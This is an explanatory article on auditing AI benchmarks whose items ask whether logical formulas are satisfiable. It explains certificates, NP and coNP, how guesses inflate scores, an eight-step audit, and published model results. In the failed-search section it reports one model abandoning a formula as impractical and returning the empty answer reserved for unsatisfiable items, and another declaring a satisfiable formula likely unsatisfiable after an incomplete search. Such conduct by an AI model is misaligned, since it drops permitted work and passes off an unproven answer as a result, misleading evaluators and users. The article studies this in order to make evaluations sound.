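# Yes-or-no answers in AI benchmarks: why a solution can be checked and "no solution" usually cannot

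## Why a solution can be checked and "no solution" usually cannot

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use the scores to compare language models and other AI systems, or to track progress over time. Since a benchmark may have thousands of problems, a program usually grades the answers. It can compare each answer with an answer key, or test it against the problem itself, for instance by putting a proposed number into an equation and checking whether the two sides are equal.

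Many benchmark problems are about whether something exists, such as a timetable without clashes, a plan that reaches the goal, or an input that crashes the program. These are decision questions, meaning questions with only two possible answers, here "yes" and "no". A system that answers "yes" to the timetable question can supply the timetable, and a program can quickly check it for clashes, however it was found. To support a "no", the system would need to prove that every possible timetable fails, and such a proof may be enormously long. In practice, systems usually answer "no" without a proof, so a grader can only compare the answer with the answer key.

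Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, have worked on this asymmetry since the early 1970s, mostly by asking whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Such formulas are now a common source of benchmark problems, and even a very small one shows the difference.

### A formula with four clauses

A logical variable is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, so "x" and "not x" are both literals. A clause joins literals with "or" and is true when at least one of them is true. A formula, in the sense that matters here, joins clauses with "and", so it is true only when every clause is. Here is one with three clauses:

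(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y)

Setting both variables to true makes the whole formula true, because the first two clauses contain x and the third contains y. An assignment is a choice of true or false for every variable, and a formula is satisfiable, or SAT for short, if at least one assignment makes it true. The assignment x = y = true is a witness, an object that shows a solution exists and that a program can check quickly. The program goes through the clauses once, even if there are a million, and looks in each for a literal that the assignment makes true. The check is the same whether the assignment came from a lucky guess or a week's search.

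Adding a fourth clause, (not x or not y), rules out the one assignment that worked, and the other three had already failed.

| x | y | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | (not x or not y) |
| true | false | (not x or y) |
| false | true | (x or not y) |
| false | false | (x or y) |

No assignment is left, so the formula is unsatisfiable (UNSAT). With two variables, the table is a proof that anyone can read through. But each additional variable doubles the number of rows. With n variables there are 2^n assignments to exclude, which is about a million for 20 variables and about 10^30 for 100.

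A refutation is a step-by-step proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, and it need not go row by row. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) refutes these same four clauses in two steps. If x is false, the clause (x or y) forces y to be true, which makes (x or not y) false. So x has to be true, and the proof can add "x" as a new clause. With x true, (not x or y) forces y to be true, which makes (not x or not y) false, so no assignment satisfies all four clauses. Formally, the second step derives the empty clause, which no assignment can make true because it has no literals.

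Two steps are only slightly less work than four rows. In larger formulas the difference can be vast, because the derived clause "x" rules out every assignment in which x is false, which is half of them no matter how many other variables the formula has. Whether "no solution" can come with usable evidence depends on how much work this kind of shortcut can avoid.

Witnesses and refutations are both certificates, which an answerer submits with an answer so that a checker can confirm it without trusting the answerer. Such trust can be misplaced even when the answerer is ordinary software. SAT solvers, the programs that engineers use to decide satisfiability, return a satisfying assignment when they find one, and a wrong assignment would fail the first check. But when a solver reports only "unsatisfiable", Philipp notes that "there is nothing to inspect". His project found wrong reports of unsatisfiability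 from clasp and z3, two established solvers, and from two more specialized ones. Many solvers can write a refutation to a file for a separate program to check, though the files can get very large. A benchmark builder who takes the answer key from a solver and skips that step is trusting the solver on every unsatisfiable item.

### NP, coNP and the length of refutations

Nobody knows whether a better way of writing proofs could give every unsatisfiable formula a short refutation. This is equivalent to the famous question of whether two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are the same.

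NP is the class of decision problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly, while no certificate passes the check when the true answer is "no". Here, "short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists call this polynomial growth. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is much faster. At n = 100, n^3 is a million, while 2^n has 31 digits. Satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate.

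coNP is the mirror image, the class of decision problems in which every "no" has a short and quickly checkable certificate. Satisfiability belongs to coNP only if every unsatisfiable formula has a short refutation of some kind. A third class, P, contains the problems that a program can solve from scratch in polynomial time. Everything in P lies in both other classes, because a checker that doubts the answer, whichever it is, can simply solve the problem again.

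In the 1970s Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow made "of some kind" precise with a very permissive definition of a proof system. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* gives a version for refutations, in which a refutation system is any polynomial-time program that takes a formula and a string of symbols and accepts some string exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The accepted string is the refutation. It can be any length, so the full table of 2^n rows qualifies, as do Philipp's two steps and any notation invented later. Cook and Reckhow proved that some refutation system has a polynomial-length refutation for every unsatisfiable formula exactly when NP = coNP.

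Suppose a proof system has a short, quickly checkable refutation of every unsatisfiable formula. Each refutation is then a witness that its formula is unsatisfiable, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains in the equivalent language of tautologies (formulas that every assignment makes true). So unsatisfiability is in NP. Every problem in coNP translates efficiently into a question about unsatisfiability, so all of coNP is in NP, and by symmetry the two classes are equal. Conversely, suppose NP = coNP. Then unsatisfiability is in NP, so by the definition of NP some fast checker accepts a short certificate for every unsatisfiable formula, and this checker is the proof system.

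If NP and coNP differ, every proof system has unsatisfiable formulas whose shortest refutations outgrow every polynomial. If they are equal, a great many negative answers become checkable. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) gives the example of two graphs, networks of points and links, that are not the same network under different labels. When two graphs do match, a relabeling that turns one into the other proves it. A proof system of the kind Cook and Reckhow described would also give us a short certificate that no relabeling works.

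*The Cook-Reckhow definition* calls the existence of such a system the main problem of proof complexity, and it remains open. The usual conjecture is that no such system exists, which would mean that NP and coNP differ. Proving this would also prove that P and NP differ. A program that solves a problem in P can also solve the version with "yes" and "no" swapped, by printing the opposite answer. If P equaled NP, the same would be true of every problem in NP, so NP would equal coNP. As of early December 2026, nobody had proved that NP and coNP differ. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the answer, still listed P versus NP as unsolved.

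That was worth checking because AI systems had just overturned or settled several related questions. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that satisfiability with three literals per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) examines what remains after the refutation. The obvious method tries all 2^n assignments. For clauses of any fixed length, the new algorithms take a number of steps whose exponent is proportional to n·log log n/√(log n) instead of n. That exponent grows more slowly than n but faster than n^0.99, so the running time is still far from polynomial. The algorithms count satisfying assignments, so they return zero for an unsatisfiable formula, and the zero alone gives a reader no more to check than the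 word "no". A complete record of the run would count as a refutation in Cook and Reckhow's permissive sense, but even though it would be shorter than the full table for large n, it would still be impractically long.

In November the same two companies proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Those classes concern how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. A program that only decides whether a solution exists need not compute any such polynomial. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's paper as resolving the algebraic problem, not the original one.

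### Short certificates can be hard to find

The asymmetry concerns what an answerer can submit and a checker can verify. It does not imply that a "yes" is easier to produce than a "no".

A witness can be very hard to find. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and no such method is known. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on formulas in a decision version, which asks for "yes" or "no", and a search version, which asks for a satisfying assignment (the witness) if there is one. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, was accurate at recognizing satisfiable formulas but often failed to produce the assignment for the harder ones. A model can therefore answer "yes" without giving a witness, just as it can answer "no" without proof, but a benchmark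 can require a witness for "yes" because a short one exists whenever "yes" is true.

Some refutations, however, are easy. A formula that contains both "x" and "not x" as clauses takes one line to refute. A program can always decide satisfiability in polynomial time if no clause has more than two literals, as in the four-clause example. The same is true of Horn formulas, in which each clause has at most one literal without a "not". Hazra and colleagues found that R1 was close to perfect on both kinds of formula.

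Sometimes a short refutation exists, but nobody can find it in reasonable time. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that this happens in resolution, the most studied proof system, unless P = NP. Resolution has a single rule: from one clause that contains x and another that contains "not x", derive the clause made of everything else in the two. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument. For any formula F, a second formula G encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a given length. If F is satisfiable, it has no refutation, so G is unsatisfiable, and a satisfying assignment of F can be used to build a short refutation of G. If F is unsatisfiable, G has no short refutation. A program that quickly found a short resolution refutation whenever one existed would succeed on G in the first case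 and fail in the second. It would therefore be a fast way to decide whether F is satisfiable, which would mean P = NP.

A benchmark that requires refutations can therefore be unfair even on problems where short ones exist. A system may have established that there is no solution, for example by exhaustive search, and still have no practical way to find the short proof.

### The claim matters, not the word

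Whether "yes" or "no" has a witness depends on how the question is worded. If the question is "does this program contain an error?", the witness for "yes" is an input on which the program misbehaves, while "no" is a claim about every possible input. If the question is instead "is this program free of errors?", that same input is a witness for "no", and "yes" is the claim about every possible input.

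Software verification uses the second wording. Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against a specification, translates each program into a set of logical queries, each of which would be satisfiable if the program could violate the specification in a particular way. It accepts the program if the solver z3 answers "unsatisfiable" to every query. As Philipp points out, the verdict "verified" is therefore only as reliable as the translation and a series of negative answers that no one can inspect. The same is true of many findings in computer security, such as that a protocol has no attack or that a piece of hardware leaks nothing through its timing. People most want to rely on findings like these, and a mistake in one is not visible.

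Claims that a solution is the best possible have the same structure. On March 18, 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data could check the length that day by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip existed took fourteen more months, according to Eurasia Review. By June 2003, researchers had established that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, and they closed the remaining gap of 69 on May 20, 2004, after computations equivalent to about 85 years on a single processor. So "is there a trip of at most 855,597 units?" had a checkable "yes" from the first day, but answering "no" to "is there one of at most 855,596?" was justified only after those computations. The answer to "is Helsgaun's trip the shortest?" is "yes", and it depends on the same computations.

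A benchmark builder should therefore look at what each answer means. If it means that something exists, that thing can serve as the witness, provided that a program can check it quickly. If it means that every candidate fails, or that every case is fine, no witness of this kind is available, whether the answer is "yes" or "no".

### Some impossibility proofs are short

Many impossibility claims do have short proofs, which is why this section's heading includes "usually." For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are cut from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Opposite corners have the same color, so 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other remain, but every domino covers one of each. This argument rules out every arrangement without checking them individually. It relies on a quantity that every covering must keep balanced, and for many impossible problems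 no one knows of such a quantity.

An unsolvable system of linear inequalities always has a short certificate that it has no solution. Suppose 2x + y ≤ 5, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 2, where x and y are now ordinary numbers. Doubling the second inequality and adding the third gives 2x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts the first. The multipliers are a complete certificate, and a checker only has to multiply and add. Philipp's certificates for z3 include steps of this type, with one fraction per inequality. These steps are called Farkas, after the mathematician who proved that suitable multipliers exist for every unsolvable system. Several other kinds of problem also have short certificates for both answers. If x and y must be whole numbers, however, an unsolvable system may have no such multipliers.

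NP and coNP describe how the work of checking an answer grows with the size of the problem, so they don't measure the difficulty of any single small formula. The formulas that Hazra and colleagues used had at most ten variables, so the largest truth table has 1,024 rows, which a computer can check instantly. On problems this small, a grader can confirm that "no solution" is true without help from the system under test.

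That settles whether the answer is right, but a benchmark is meant to test the system that gave it. Hazra and colleagues presented many of their formulas as restaurant orders. Each person at a table has likes and dislikes, and the model has to list which dishes to order and which to leave out so that everyone is satisfied, or return two empty lists if no order will work. When a model fills in the lists, a program can check the order against each person's preferences, so a correct order is at least a real solution to the problem. Two empty lists can only be compared with the label that a SAT solver gave the formula beforehand. One model may have ruled out all 1,024 possible orders, another may have tried a dozen and stopped, and a third may have seen a long list of preferences and guessed that no order would work. If the label is "unsatisfiable", all three are marked correct, and their empty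 lists don't show how they reached the answer.

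## How answers of "no solution" can be guessed, and how to measure it

A system can correctly answer that a problem has no solution without proving it. It can answer "no" every time, guess from the problem's length or shape, or search for a solution and give up. Each method affects the rest of the scores differently, and a benchmark builder can measure much of the risk of correct guesses before testing any model.

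### Giving the same answer every time

The constant-answer baseline is the score a system gets by giving the same answer to every item. If a share u of the items is unsolvable, always answering "no" scores u and always answering "yes" scores 1 − u, so a system has to beat the larger of the two. That score is 50% only when the labels are evenly split, and in published sets they often aren't. Hazra and colleagues generated formulas with two literals per clause, and Horn formulas, over a wide range of clause densities (the number of clauses divided by the number of variables). Most were unsatisfiable. An earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2024), used 60,000 generated formulas with three literals per clause, and two thirds were satisfiable. *Randomly generated instances*, a page about a set of test problems for SAT solvers, describes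 50 formulas, 16 of them satisfiable.

| Set of formulas | Satisfiable | Best constant answer | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two literals per clause | 4,860 of 29,600 | "unsatisfiable" | 83.6% | 0.91 | 50% |
| Horn | 5,036 of 31,200 | "unsatisfiable" | 83.9% | 0.91 | 50% |
| Three literals per clause | 39,909 of 60,000 | "satisfiable" | 66.5% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Solver test set | 16 of 50 | "unsatisfiable" | 68.0% | 0.81 | 50% |
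| Evenly split | half | either | 50.0% | 0.67 | 50% |

A model that scores 80% on the first set does worse than a program that always gives the same answer. Researchers usually test models on a sample of such a pool, so they have to calculate the baseline from the items in that sample.

F1, a common alternative to accuracy, can make the constant answer look even better. It combines precision and recall for one label, which the tester chooses to call "positive". Precision (P) is the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall (R) is the share of positive items that the system finds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If a share p of the items are positive, a system that always gives the positive answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of p. Its F1 is therefore 2p/(1 + p), which is higher than its accuracy, p, unless every item is positive. If the tester calls the other label positive,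 the same answers have an F1 of zero.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) ran into a more extreme version of this in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*. They generated 320 random formulas at each of five clause densities and scored each density separately. At the lowest density every formula was satisfiable, so any model that answered "satisfiable" at least once had perfect precision. At the highest densities every formula was unsatisfiable, so recall for "satisfiable" was undefined. The Matthews correlation coefficient, another common measure, shows how closely answers follow labels on a scale from −1 to 1. Its formula divides by a product of four totals: the number of items with each label and the number of answers of each kind. If a model gives only one answer, or all the items in a group have the same label, one of these totals is zero and the coefficient is undefined. This is why the paper's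 plots have gaps at many densities.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on solvable items and the accuracy on unsolvable ones. If a system answers "no" at a rate g regardless of the item, it is right on a share 1 − g of the solvable items and a share g of the unsolvable ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore one half for every g, including g = 0 (always "yes") and g = 1 (always "no"). This score doesn't depend on the label mix, so a system can't gain by learning which label is more common. Each group of items for which a tester reports balanced accuracy must contain both labels.

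Balanced accuracy is more informative when printed with the two accuracies it averages. A model that scores 80% on both solvable and unsolvable items has the same balanced accuracy as one that scores 60% on solvable items and 100% on unsolvable ones, but the second model may never have proved that an item has no solution.

### Counting clauses

A system can use cues in each item to beat every constant answer without trying to solve the item. The best-known cue is the number of clauses per variable in random formulas with three literals per clause. A program usually generates these formulas by picking three different variables for each clause and negating each variable with probability one half. Formulas generated this way are nearly always satisfiable if they have few clauses per variable and nearly always unsatisfiable if they have many.

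A clause with three literals is false for one of the eight ways to set its variables, so a given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8 and all m clauses of a random formula with probability (7/8)^m. A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, so the expected number that satisfy it is 2^n(7/8)^m. This number drops below one when the density m/n passes ln 2/ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Above that density, the fraction of formulas that are satisfiable approaches zero as n grows. The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable formulas happens at a lower density, because satisfying assignments are unevenly spread over formulas. At a density of 5, most formulas have none, but a few have so many that the average is still above one.

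For very large formulas, the changeover happens near a density of 4.27. Mu and Hoos (2015), in *Empirical Complexity of Random 3-SAT*, cite an estimate of 4.26675 ± 0.00015 from statistical physics methods. *The complexity threshold of random 3-SAT* describes the existence of a single threshold as a conjecture that experiments support. Small formulas change over at higher densities, which matters more for a benchmark. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, used thousands of formulas of each size to measure the density at which half are satisfiable. They found about 4.55 for 20 variables and 4.27 for 200. With three variables, it takes around 19 clauses to reach that point, a density above 6. Hazra and colleagues used formulas with at most ten variables, most of which are still satisfiable at a density of 4.27.

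Always giving the more common answer scores above 50% even when the density is only slightly away from the point where half the formulas are satisfiable. Larrabee and Tsuji (1992), in *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas*, tested 500 formulas at each of several densities, for sizes from 50 to 170 variables. At a density of 4.2, about 68% were satisfiable at every size, give or take 3 points. If a benchmark builder rounds the threshold to 4.2 and generates every item at that density, a model that always answers "satisfiable" will score about 68%.

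We can use these curves to calculate how clause counting would score on a wider mix of formulas, such as the one Zhang and colleagues used. Their mix has 75-variable formulas in equal numbers at densities of 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5. Clause counting answers "satisfiable" below a density of 4.3 and "unsatisfiable" above it.

| Clause density | Share satisfiable | Score of the rule |
|---|---|---|
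| 3.5 | all | 100% |
| 4.0 | at least 65% | at least 65% |
| 4.5 | less than half | more than 50% |
| 5.0 | none | 100% |
| 5.5 | none | 100% |

The entries for 3.5, 5.0 and 5.5 come from Zhang and colleagues' own sample. At 4.0 the share must be at least as high as at 4.2, where Larrabee and Tsuji's lower margin is 65%. At 4.5 it must be below one half, because Crawford and Auton's formula puts the halfway point for 75 variables at about 4.30. The average of the five scores is therefore at least 83%, and probably around 90%, since the curves fall steeply between 4.2 and 4.5. A constant answer scores at most about 67% on the same mix. The rule keeps its advantage under balanced accuracy, where the same bounds give it at least 82%, because it is right on most items of both kinds.

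The cutoff of 4.3 is specific to this recipe, so each benchmark needs its own curve. Crawford and Auton warn that density means little for formulas from other sources, such as translated scheduling problems. The formulas in the first table's solver test set come from a different random recipe. They have 100 variables and 800 or 900 clauses, so their densities are 8 and 9, yet almost a third are satisfiable.

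Rewriting the formulas as stories doesn't hide how many clauses they have. In the restaurant puzzles of Hazra and colleagues, each clause becomes one person, so a formula with many clauses becomes a long list of people. They suggest that language models may associate long inputs with unsatisfiability, which would give the right answer for most of their formulas.

Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Language Satisfiability*, removed most of this cue from their test. Each item is a set of English sentences such as "Every carpenter admires some writer", and a system has to decide whether all the sentences could be true together. The counterpart of clause density is the number of sentences per common noun and, for some kinds of sentence, also the number of sentences per transitive verb. They generated random sets to measure how often sets with each combination of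 these numbers were satisfiable, and kept only combinations for which the chance was between 35% and 65%. A rule that uses only these numbers does best by choosing the likelier answer for each combination, so its expected accuracy is at most 65%.

### Training a classifier that cannot solve the problems

A builder would first think of size and density as cues. To look for others, the builder can train a simple classifier on features that are quick to compute but far too crude for solving the items, then test it on items it has not seen. A system could match the classifier's accuracy without solving anything.

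Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012), in *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, predicted whether random formulas were satisfiable at the halfway point, where clause counting is useless. They generated 1,000 formulas for each of 21 sizes, from 100 to 600 variables, and computed 61 features of each formula. For each size, they put 60% of the satisfiable formulas and 60% of the unsatisfiable ones in a training set and the rest in a test set, then trained 99 decision trees that voted on the label. The median accuracy over 25 different splits was roughly 70% to 75%, against 50% for random guessing, and it did not fall as the formulas got larger. With 400 formulas in a test set, random guessing would score within 5 points of 50% about 95% of the time.

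The predictions depended mostly on two features. One measures how unevenly each variable appears with and without "not". If x appears in ten clauses and "not x" in two, setting x to true satisfies ten clauses and leaves only two for other variables to satisfy, so lopsided formulas tend to be easier to satisfy. The other feature comes from a relaxed version of the problem in which variables can take any value between 0 and 1. A linear program finds the best such values, and the feature measures how much their distance from 0 or 1 varies between variables. A decision tree with three leaves, using only these two features and trained only on the 100-variable formulas, was right more than 65% of the time at every size. A language model is unlikely to solve a linear program while answering, but it might well detect that most of the literals have no "not".

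The builder has to leave out features whose computation can solve the formula. In earlier work, Xu and colleagues reached 86% accuracy on formulas with 400 variables, but some of their features came from short runs of a solver, which sometimes finished and so gave the answer. Without such features, accuracy at that size was 72%. The lower figure is the relevant one for an audit, because none of those answers came from solving the formula.

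The accuracy of guessing also depends heavily on the collection of formulas. A classifier using features from *SATfeatPy* (2022), a program that computes standard formula features, labeled more than 99% of its test formulas correctly. On a benchmark like that, a nearly perfect score on yes-or-no answers would not be evidence that a model had solved the formulas. A benchmark builder can't assume that the 70% Xu and colleagues found for random formulas holds elsewhere.

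For a benchmark given to language models, the features should include anything a reader could notice at a glance, such as the number of variables and clauses, the density, the length of the prompt, the share of negated literals, the template, and counts of individual words. If the same formula appears both as a list of clauses and as a story, both versions should go on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise the classifier can label the test version correctly by matching it to the training version. It also helps to train one classifier on size and density and another on wording alone. If the second classifier succeeds, the cause may be as simple as a person's name that the generator used only in unsolvable stories.

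A high score doesn't show that any particular model uses the cue. Testing for that requires items on which the cue suggests the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues made some by generating formulas at densities between 3.5 and 4.0 and discarding the satisfiable ones. Clause counting scores zero on the remaining formulas, but always answering "unsatisfiable" scores 100%, so a tester has to mix in satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. Their matched pairs of formulas, which a later section covers, extend this approach.

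A low score is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows only that this classifier could not predict the answers well from these features. A large language model, trained on a great deal of text, may respond to patterns that the features don't cover.

### Searching and not finding

A system that tries to solve every item can still answer "no solution" without having shown that none exists. A failed-search answer is a "no" that a system gives because its search found nothing. Many ordinary programs can give only this kind of "no". Crawford and Auton note that some algorithms are good at finding solutions but can never show that there are none, and stop after a set number of tries.

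Language models do this too. Hazra and colleagues followed the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 on a satisfiable formula with ten variables. It tried assignments, backed up at contradictions, and left part of the search tree unexplored. Then it wrote that "every path I try leads to a contradiction" and concluded that the formula might be unsatisfiable. In another example, a language model wrote that solving the formula by hand was impractical and returned an empty dictionary. The instructions reserved this output for formulas with no satisfying assignment, so on an unsatisfiable formula a grader would have marked the refusal correct.

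Suppose a system finds a witness for a share w of the solvable items and answers "no" to everything else. It scores w on solvable items and 100% on unsolvable ones, without refuting any item. If a share u of the items is unsolvable, its total accuracy is u + (1 − u)w, which is 90% for u = 0.5 and w = 0.8. At w = 0, the system answers "no" to every item and its accuracy is u.

How much is one of its negative answers worth? Out of all items, a share u is unsolvable and gets a "no", and a share (1 − u)(1 − w) is solvable and gets a "no" by mistake. So the probability that a "no" is right is

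u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − w)).

With u = 0.5 and w = 0.8 this is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. The table gives other cases.

| Share of items that are unsolvable | w = 50% | w = 80% | w = 95% | w = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% | 92% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

A failed search multiplies the odds of "unsolvable" by 1/(1 − w), which is 5 for w = 0.8 and 100 for w = 0.99. A thorough search that fails is therefore good evidence, and people often rely on it, as Xu and colleagues did in the study above. Their solver failed to settle two formulas with 575 variables and 117 with 600 variables in ten hours each. They then ran a different program on each formula five times, for ten hours per run, and labeled the formulas unsatisfiable when it found no solution. Their main reason was that ten hours was over 100 times the longest this program had needed on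 any solvable formula with 600 variables. They told readers who were uncomfortable with this to ignore the results for those sizes.

That inference is reasonable, but it has a weakness that every estimate of w shares. A formula counts as solvable only after some program has solved it. If a few solvable formulas are too hard for every available program, the comparison omits them and w looks higher than it is.

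The average w can also be wrong for a particular item. Most of the language models that Hazra and colleagues tested did better on formulas with many satisfying assignments than on formulas with few. If half of the solvable items are easy, and the system solves all of those and 60% of the hard ones, then w is 80% overall. But if half of the hard-looking items are unsolvable, a "no" on one of them is right with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71%. Running the same system again may not help much, because a system that misses a clause once may miss it every time. If the failures were independent, three of them at w = 0.8 would raise the 83% to 99%.

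The formula also depends on u, which is a property of the benchmark. If a system's negative answers are 83% reliable on an evenly split test, the same system's negative answers are only 36% reliable where one problem in ten is unsolvable. A refutation or a complete search is valid whatever u is. A search that stops early supports only a probability, which may be enough for an engineer to stop looking for a better timetable but would be a poor basis for declaring that a safety system can never fail.

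To test whether a system answers "no" just because its search failed, a tester can require a witness with every "yes" and record how often the system answers "no" to solvable items. The tester can then reduce the time or number of tokens the system may use. If the system answers "no" whenever it finds no solution, its accuracy will fall on solvable items and stay near 100% on unsolvable ones. A system that answers "no" only after a refutation would lose accuracy on both, because refutations also take time and tokens. The test assumes that the system doesn't start guessing or otherwise change its method when the limit is reduced.

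### Correcting for guesses

A tester might hope to subtract the guesses from the score. Examiners have long done this for multiple-choice tests, and the same algebra applies here. Let a be the accuracy on unsolvable items. Suppose the system truly refutes a share k of them and answers "no" to the rest at a rate g. Then

a = k + (1 − k)g.

Moving g to the left gives a − g = k(1 − g), so

k = (a − g)/(1 − g).

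If a is 90% and g is 50%, the system has refuted 80% of the items. If g is 80%, it has refuted half of them. If g is 90%, it has refuted none. Having only two possible answers doesn't make g 50%, because a system may favor one answer when it guesses. Most of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned strongly toward "satisfiable", which means g is low and there is little to subtract for guessing.

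Solvable items are the natural place to estimate g, because they have no correct refutation. Suppose the system gives a valid witness for a share s of them and answers "no" to a share f. It gives no valid witness for a share 1 − s, and any "no" among these is a guess or an error, so g = f/(1 − s). For example, a system might give valid witnesses for 60% of solvable items, answer "no" to 30%, and answer "yes" without a valid witness to the other 10%. Then g is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If a is 90% on the unsolvable items, k is 60%. Using 30% for g, without dividing by 1 − s, would wrongly give a k of 86%.

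The estimate assumes that the system answers "no" as often on unsolvable items it can't refute as on solvable items for which it has no valid witness. It also assumes that the system always answers "no" when it has a refutation. Finally, it assumes that mistaken refutations, like R1's on the satisfiable formula, are about as common on both kinds of item, since it counts them as guesses.

Surface cues break the first of these assumptions and can cause a large error. Suppose a system refutes only 20% of the unsolvable items and guesses the rest from their clause density. The unsolvable items have more clauses, so the system guesses "no" on 85% of those it can't refute, but on only 30% of the solvable items it fails to solve. Its accuracy on unsolvable items is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85, or 88%. A tester who takes g = 30% from the solvable items will conclude that the system refuted 83%. Estimating g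 separately for each size and density, using groups that contain both solvable and unsolvable items, removes this error.

The correction is undefined for a failed-search system, which answers "no" to every item it can't solve. For such a system g = 1 and a = 1, so the formula becomes 0/0, and any value of k from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. Scoring one-word answers therefore can't distinguish a system that refutes every unsolvable item from one that refutes none, if both answer "no" whenever they find no witness.

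The estimate becomes noisy well before that point. With 100 unsolvable items and a = 90%, the standard error of a is 3 points. The formula divides by 1 − g, so at g = 75% the standard error of k is 12 points, even if g is known exactly. A negative k means that the system's rate of "no" answers on unsolvable items was lower than the guessing rate. That can happen by chance, but if it persists in a large sample, one of the assumptions is false.

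### The audit, step by step

The first four steps need only the benchmark and its answer key, so a builder can finish them before paying for any model runs.

1. Count the solvable and unsolvable items in the sample that models will see, and in every subgroup that will get its own score. Write down the better constant answer for each. Add items to any subgroup that has only one label.
2. Plot the share of solvable items against size, density and prompt length. Choose the best cutoff for each on half of the items and score it on the other half.
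3. Train a simple classifier on size, density and wording, without any feature that comes from running a solver. Split the items within each label, keep versions of the same problem together, and repeat with different splits.
4. If the cutoff or the classifier clearly beats the constant answer, look at which features it uses. Replace items until both labels are common at each value of those features, then train again from scratch, because the replacements may have brought in a new cue.
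5. Run the models and require a witness with every "yes". Report accuracy on solvable and unsolvable items separately, next to the balanced accuracy and the scores from steps 1 to 3.
6. Compute w from the valid witnesses, and from it the probability that a "no" is right. Give the value of u along with it, and repeat the calculation for the share of unsolvable problems expected in actual use.
7. Run part of the benchmark again with a much smaller budget of time or tokens, and compare the drop on solvable items with the drop on unsolvable ones.
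8. Estimate g within groups of similar size and density, and compute k with its margin of error. If g is close to 1, leave k out of the report and ask for refutations.

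## What language models' scores on unsatisfiable problems show

Several research groups have tested language models on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas and reported accuracy separately for each. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what AI systems can do now. The results are still useful to benchmark builders because several of these models scored well on one label while giving almost no evidence that they had solved anything.

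### Puzzles made from formulas

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned 2,100 formulas into logic puzzles. A program sampled each formula, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, invented a story for it. In one story, the variables are statements such as "Alice performs in jazz", and each clause becomes a condition, such as "either Carol does not perform in rock or Bob performs in jazz". The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together. To catch bad translations, the researchers had a language model turn the conditions back into a formula and used a solver to check that it had the same label as the original. They discarded puzzles that failed. Reviewers who read 100 examples found 97% of the clause translations correct.

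The models had no tools. They had to give an assignment if they thought the puzzle was satisfiable, or explain the conflict if they didn't, and then finish with one of the two labels. The published percentages are consistent with an even split between satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles at each level of difficulty, so a model that always gave the same label would score 50%.

On the hard puzzles, which have 31 to 50 conditions, the 22 models averaged 67.3% on satisfiable items and 39.3% on unsatisfiable ones.

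| Model | Hard satisfiable | Hard unsatisfiable | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 13.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% | 62.3% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-7B | 20.4% | 42.1% | 31.2% |
| Average of 22 models | 67.3% | 39.3% | 53.3% |

If every error was the opposite label, the average model answered "satisfiable" to 67.3% of the satisfiable puzzles and 60.7% of the unsatisfiable ones, so its answer hardly depended on whether the puzzle was satisfiable. Under the same assumption, GPT-4o's rate was 81.1% for both kinds, so its labels on hard puzzles carried no information about satisfiability, even though its accuracy on satisfiable puzzles alone would have made it look fairly capable.

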